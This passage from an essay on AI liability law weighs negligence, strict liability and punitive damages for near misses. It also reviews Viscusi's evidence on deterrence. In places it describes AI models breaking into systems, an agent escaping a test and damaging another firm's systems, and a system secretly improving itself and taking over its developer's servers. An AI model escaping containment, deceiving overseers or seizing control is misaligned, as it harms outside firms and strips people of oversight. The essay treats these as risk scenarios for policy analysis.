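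Research on juries supports the worry. Viscusi, the economist who compared states with and without punitive damages, gives an example in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998). A company could spend $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a $3 billion loss, about the cost of a major plane crash. The expected loss is $3,000, so the precaution is not worth $10,000. But after a crash, jurors may compare the $10,000 with the $3 billion and conclude that the company was reckless not to spend it.

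In experiments that Viscusi (2002) describes in *How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency*, mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost and were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards. According to the law review article *Corporate risk analysis*, even a sound risk analysis can lead jurors to add punitive damages. This is a problem for Weil's proposal, which depends on developers estimating the risk of catastrophe and juries using such estimates calmly.

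Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve the problem. Victims would no longer need to show what the company knew, but evidence of knowledge would still increase awards, and victims would still have to prove which model hurt them. For example, criminals might use a model for cyberattacks. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, its logs may contain evidence that an attacker used it, but if the developer publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove that. Publishing the weights is riskier, yet less likely to lead to a successful claim. Under a negligence rule, a jury could at least treat the decision to publish them as careless.

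Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but make it easier for victims to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, he would let the jury infer, without further proof, that the developer was careless. The company would then benefit less from not knowing about its model's risks, because victims could get their case to a jury without its internal records.

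He also disputes Weil's claim that courts applying negligence law cannot question the decision to build or release a dangerous system. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could apply the same reasoning to an AI model. This argument is strong for released models, but it is less clear that a court would extend it to a decision to start training one.

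Legislators could also penalize ignorance. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that injures someone and either fails to discover and disclose the accident or has not taken reasonable steps to do so. He suggests similar penalties for a developer that has not hired credible independent investigators or has skipped a precaution that a comparable company used. After a catastrophe, directors might have to pay damages personally.

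These rules would reverse the incentive where accidents lead to lawsuits. They would do nothing about a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He wants laws that require developers to investigate risks beforehand and give independent experts the power to check that they do.

### A company with nothing left to lose

A company that could not pay for a disaster has no financial reason to prefer it to one five times worse. Charging the company for near misses could give it a reason to choose the safer of two releases, if the riskier one also led to larger charges. But the charges could also push a company into taking more risks.

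Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has an accident and expects to owe $60 billion after a trial in three years. Before then, it could start a rushed project with a 10% chance of making $100 billion and a 90% chance of losing $20 billion. The project loses $8 billion on average, so a healthy firm would reject it. But this firm's shareholders will get nothing without the project, and if it succeeds they will have $90 billion left after paying the damages, so it is worth $9 billion to them on average. The victims' expected payment would fall from $50 billion to $33 billion.

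Ramakrishnan warns that a developer in financial trouble might race even faster towards superhuman AI as a "gamble for resurrection". A government rescue would not remove the temptation, because the directors would still expect to lose money and status if the company failed.

This is a particular problem for Hanson's formula, which produces its largest awards when a company has just shown that its system is dangerous. A court could respond by freezing the company's assets or ordering it to stop the project. But American courts rarely freeze a defendant's assets before a judgment, so legislators would probably need to authorize it.

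### Rivals in a race

Liability makes a company pay for its own accidents, but not for harm caused by the pressure it puts on its rivals. If one developer announces a breakthrough, others may cut their safety tests short to catch up. Weil writes in his essay that making the first developer pay for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

In theory, no one needs to charge the first company for an announcement that makes its rivals hurry. If each rival had to pay for all the risk it created by hurrying, it would hurry only when the benefit justified the risk. But a rival that can't pay for a catastrophe doesn't bear all of that risk, so the announcement makes the world more dangerous and no one pays for the added danger.

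The prize for winning may also be much larger than the damages. For example, two equally matched companies might compete for a market worth $500 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser. If taking three extra months to make its system safer lowers one company's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, the delay costs it $100 billion on average. The company would lose money by delaying if that reduced its expected damages by only $10 billion.

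If both companies delayed, each would still have a 50% chance of winning, and both would be safer. Liability can make both delay only if it is large enough to make each company delay on its own. An agreement between the companies, or a rule that applied to both, could get them to delay with much smaller penalties.

Safety research has a similar problem. Suppose a new method of detecting deceptive models would cost $300 million to develop and would save each of five companies $100 million in expected damages. Together they would save $500 million, but a company that paid for the research alone would lose $200 million, because its rivals could copy the method for free. Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies for such research.

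### Foreign developers and governments

American courts can easily collect from a developer with customers, offices and data centres in the United States, but they have much less power over one with little property there. A foreign developer that owed $20 billion but had $2 billion in American assets would stand to lose only a tenth of the award unless a court in its own country enforced the rest.

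Strict American rules might also lead companies to develop their most dangerous systems elsewhere. Weil calls this regulatory arbitrage and proposes treaties in which each country agrees to enforce the others' liability judgments. Such a treaty would have to cover punitive damages explicitly, because German and French courts have refused to enforce large American punitive awards. The countries where rival developers are based would also have to join, and they may see little benefit in making their own companies pay Americans for disasters that did not happen.

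Moving abroad would not help an American company avoid liability much if it kept its American customers, since a court could still seize their payments. Developers that never depended on the American market would be harder to deter.

Governments are even harder to influence through liability. Many have legal immunity from lawsuits, and Weil points out that officials care more about political consequences than about damages that taxpayers would pay. If a government took over the leading AI companies during an intelligence explosion, liability would lose most of its deterrent effect.

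### The useful work that liability might stop

Hanson claims that his rule would do little harm if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, because there would be few near misses and few lawsuits. Critics of AI liability think it would do much wider harm.

Ball observes that many successful American technologies have had some protection from lawsuits, including COVID-19 vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches and mobile phone towers. Software companies have mostly avoided liability too, because courts have found it hard to say what a careful programmer should do and because users accept contracts that disclaim responsibility. Ball fears that liability could halt the industry's growth.

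His examples show that protected industries can thrive, but not that liability would have stopped them. Governments often protect a technology because they already expect it to be valuable. Cars and passenger aircraft became huge industries while their makers faced lawsuits.

Ramakrishnan argues more precisely that developers earn only part of the benefit their models bring to society, whereas strict liability makes them pay for all the harm. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software might let defenders prevent $5 billion of damage, help criminals cause $2 billion, and earn its developer $1 billion in sales. If the developer had to pay for the criminals' damage, it would lose $1 billion by releasing the model, so it wouldn't release it. Under a negligence rule, a jury could decide that the release was reasonable because the benefits exceeded the harm.

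This objection applies more to a general rule of strict liability than to Hanson's list, since most of his conditions concern what an AI system does on its own initiative. But his formula could be very costly if an explosion is impossible. With M at $1 million and F at 3, an ordinary shopping agent's $2,000 mistake could cost its owner about $9 million, so a thousand such mistakes in a year would cost companies about $9 billion for $2 million of harm. Hanson's claim that the cost would be low therefore holds only if M and F are small or if minor accidents don't count.

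Today's constitutional limits on punitive damages would prevent most of that excess. If punitive damages were nine times the loss, a company would pay $20,000 in total for a $2,000 mistake. The same limits remove most of the deterrence for serious near misses.

Ball's suggested compromises would protect companies that followed a regulator's rules or the industry's best practices. This would make their liability much more predictable. It would also remove their incentive to take any precaution that the rules had missed, which is the incentive Weil most wants liability to provide. Ball says his preferred system, in which AI agents would negotiate contracts to share risks, probably would not cover catastrophes by itself.

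### What liability has done in other industries

No one has tested damages for near misses, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary punitive damages. Viscusi's 1998 study, *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared the four states that did not allow punitive damages at the time (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the other 46 and the District of Columbia. In its figures, the four states did not have worse safety records, which they should have had if punitive damages made companies more careful.

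| Measure | Four states without punitive damages | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–92 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Facilities that reduced toxic discharges | 36% | 36% |
| Deaths from medical mishaps per 100,000 people | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 31.0 | 35.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Viscusi also ran regressions that controlled for factors such as income and the mix of industries, and again found no significant deterrent effect. Exxon, which was then appealing the $5 billion award against it, helped pay for the research.

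Luban claimed to find 13 errors in Viscusi's argument in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages* (1998). He told Multinational Monitor that one of his objections was that few businesses operate in only one state. A chemical company with a plant in Nebraska may also fear a jury in Texas, he argued, so its Nebraska plant will be safer than it would be if no state allowed punitive damages. Viscusi replied in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages* (1998) that he had left out nationally sold products such as cars and concentrated on local risks such as chemical spills and medical errors.

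Theodore Eisenberg, a law professor at Cornell, published another response, *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages* (1998). Both critics gave reasons why Viscusi's data might not settle the question, but according to Viscusi, neither offered evidence that punitive damages deter. He agreed that no statistical test could prove that the effect was zero.

The comparison is also weak because the four states had only about 7% of the country's population and may have been safer for reasons that the regressions missed. One of Viscusi's own results suggests that something besides punitive damages was affecting accident rates. States that let insurers pay punitive damages had 16.7 chemical accidents per 100,000 people, compared with 10.8 in states that did not, as one would expect if punitive damages worked only when the company had to pay them itself. But the states with no punitive damages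 did at least as well as either group.

Ordinary punitive damages may also have been too small to deter companies. Luban estimated that they were awarded in about 3% of the cases that plaintiffs won before a jury, with an average award of $735,000. That adds about $22,000 to the expected cost of each case a defendant loses. Viscusi's study is good evidence that rare awards of that size do not make companies noticeably safer, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a reliable charge of $20 billion.

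Viscusi thinks punitive damages fail mainly because companies cannot predict them. Eisenberg and several colleagues studied almost 3,000 trials in 75 counties and concluded that the awards were fairly predictable. Viscusi answered that their model explained only 12% of the variation in whether a jury awarded punitive damages. It explained the size of the awards better, but partly because it used the victim's compensation, which a company cannot know when it decides how careful to be.

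The argument continued for years. In the Exxon case, the Supreme Court used data from Eisenberg, Heise and Wells to call punitive awards unpredictable. The three objected in *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010), where they found that the data did not support this concern.

Viscusi's more useful point for AI companies is that a firm has to know which of its decisions will change what it pays, not just that toxic chemical cases lead to larger awards than car crashes. An AI developer would need to know that retraining a deceptive model would reduce its expected damages by more than a cheap filter would. Hanson's formula would make the arithmetic predictable, but a developer could not use it to predict how many of its conditions a jury would find had been met.

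Workers' compensation provides better evidence that payments can make companies safer. Employers pay for injuries at work without anyone having to prove fault, and the amounts differ between states. Viscusi, citing his earlier research with Michael Moore, says these differences have dramatic effects and have reduced workplace deaths by a third. He also cites research showing that factories' water pollution responds strongly to how strictly regulators enforce the rules.

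Workers' compensation has advantages that liability for near misses would lack. Injuries at work are common, the victim and employer know each other, and a schedule sets the amount. An insurer can therefore see which employers have more accidents and charge them more. Near misses would be rare and hard to recognise, and each might lead to a long argument over what it meant. The evidence supports charging companies for harm, but it is stronger for small, regular and predictable charges than for rare and enormous ones.

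More liability does not always mean fewer deaths. In 2007, the economists Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found that accidental death rates were lower in states that capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering, or required stronger evidence for punitive damages. One possible reason is that liability raises the price of medicines and safety equipment. Ball's concern is similar, although a developer's most dangerous experiments are not much like medicines.

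Lawsuits can also change behaviour without a large award. Ramakrishnan cites research in which damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it had to pay. He also cites evidence that lawyers for injured drivers helped bring about car recalls by investigating defects. A negligence case against an AI developer could expose ignored alarms and rushed tests, even if a judge later cut the punitive damages to a small sum.

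Reputation may have less effect on AI companies. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion a few months after it disclosed the break-ins by its models. They may have cared about the incidents but thought the company's prospects mattered more.

### Five situations

The table assumes that American law charged for near misses and that courts allowed large awards, neither of which was true by December 2026.

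| Situation | What liability could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent accidentally escapes from a test and damages another firm's systems | Give the developer a strong reason to improve containment and act on alarms | Escapes that nobody traces, and verdicts that arrive after a fast explosion |
| A criminal misuses a model | Encourage the developer to monitor users and restrict dangerous abilities | Attacks with published models that victims can't identify, and disasters too large to pay for |
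| A system secretly improves itself inside the company | Very little before it harms an outsider, unless an insurer has access and can object | Takeovers of the company's own servers, which leave nobody outside to sue |
| Several developers race to build more capable AI | Make each one pay for some of the risk it creates | The pressure each puts on its rivals, and prizes larger than any likely award |
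| A foreign developer causes the accident | Reach its American property and income | Assets abroad, and projects run by governments with immunity |
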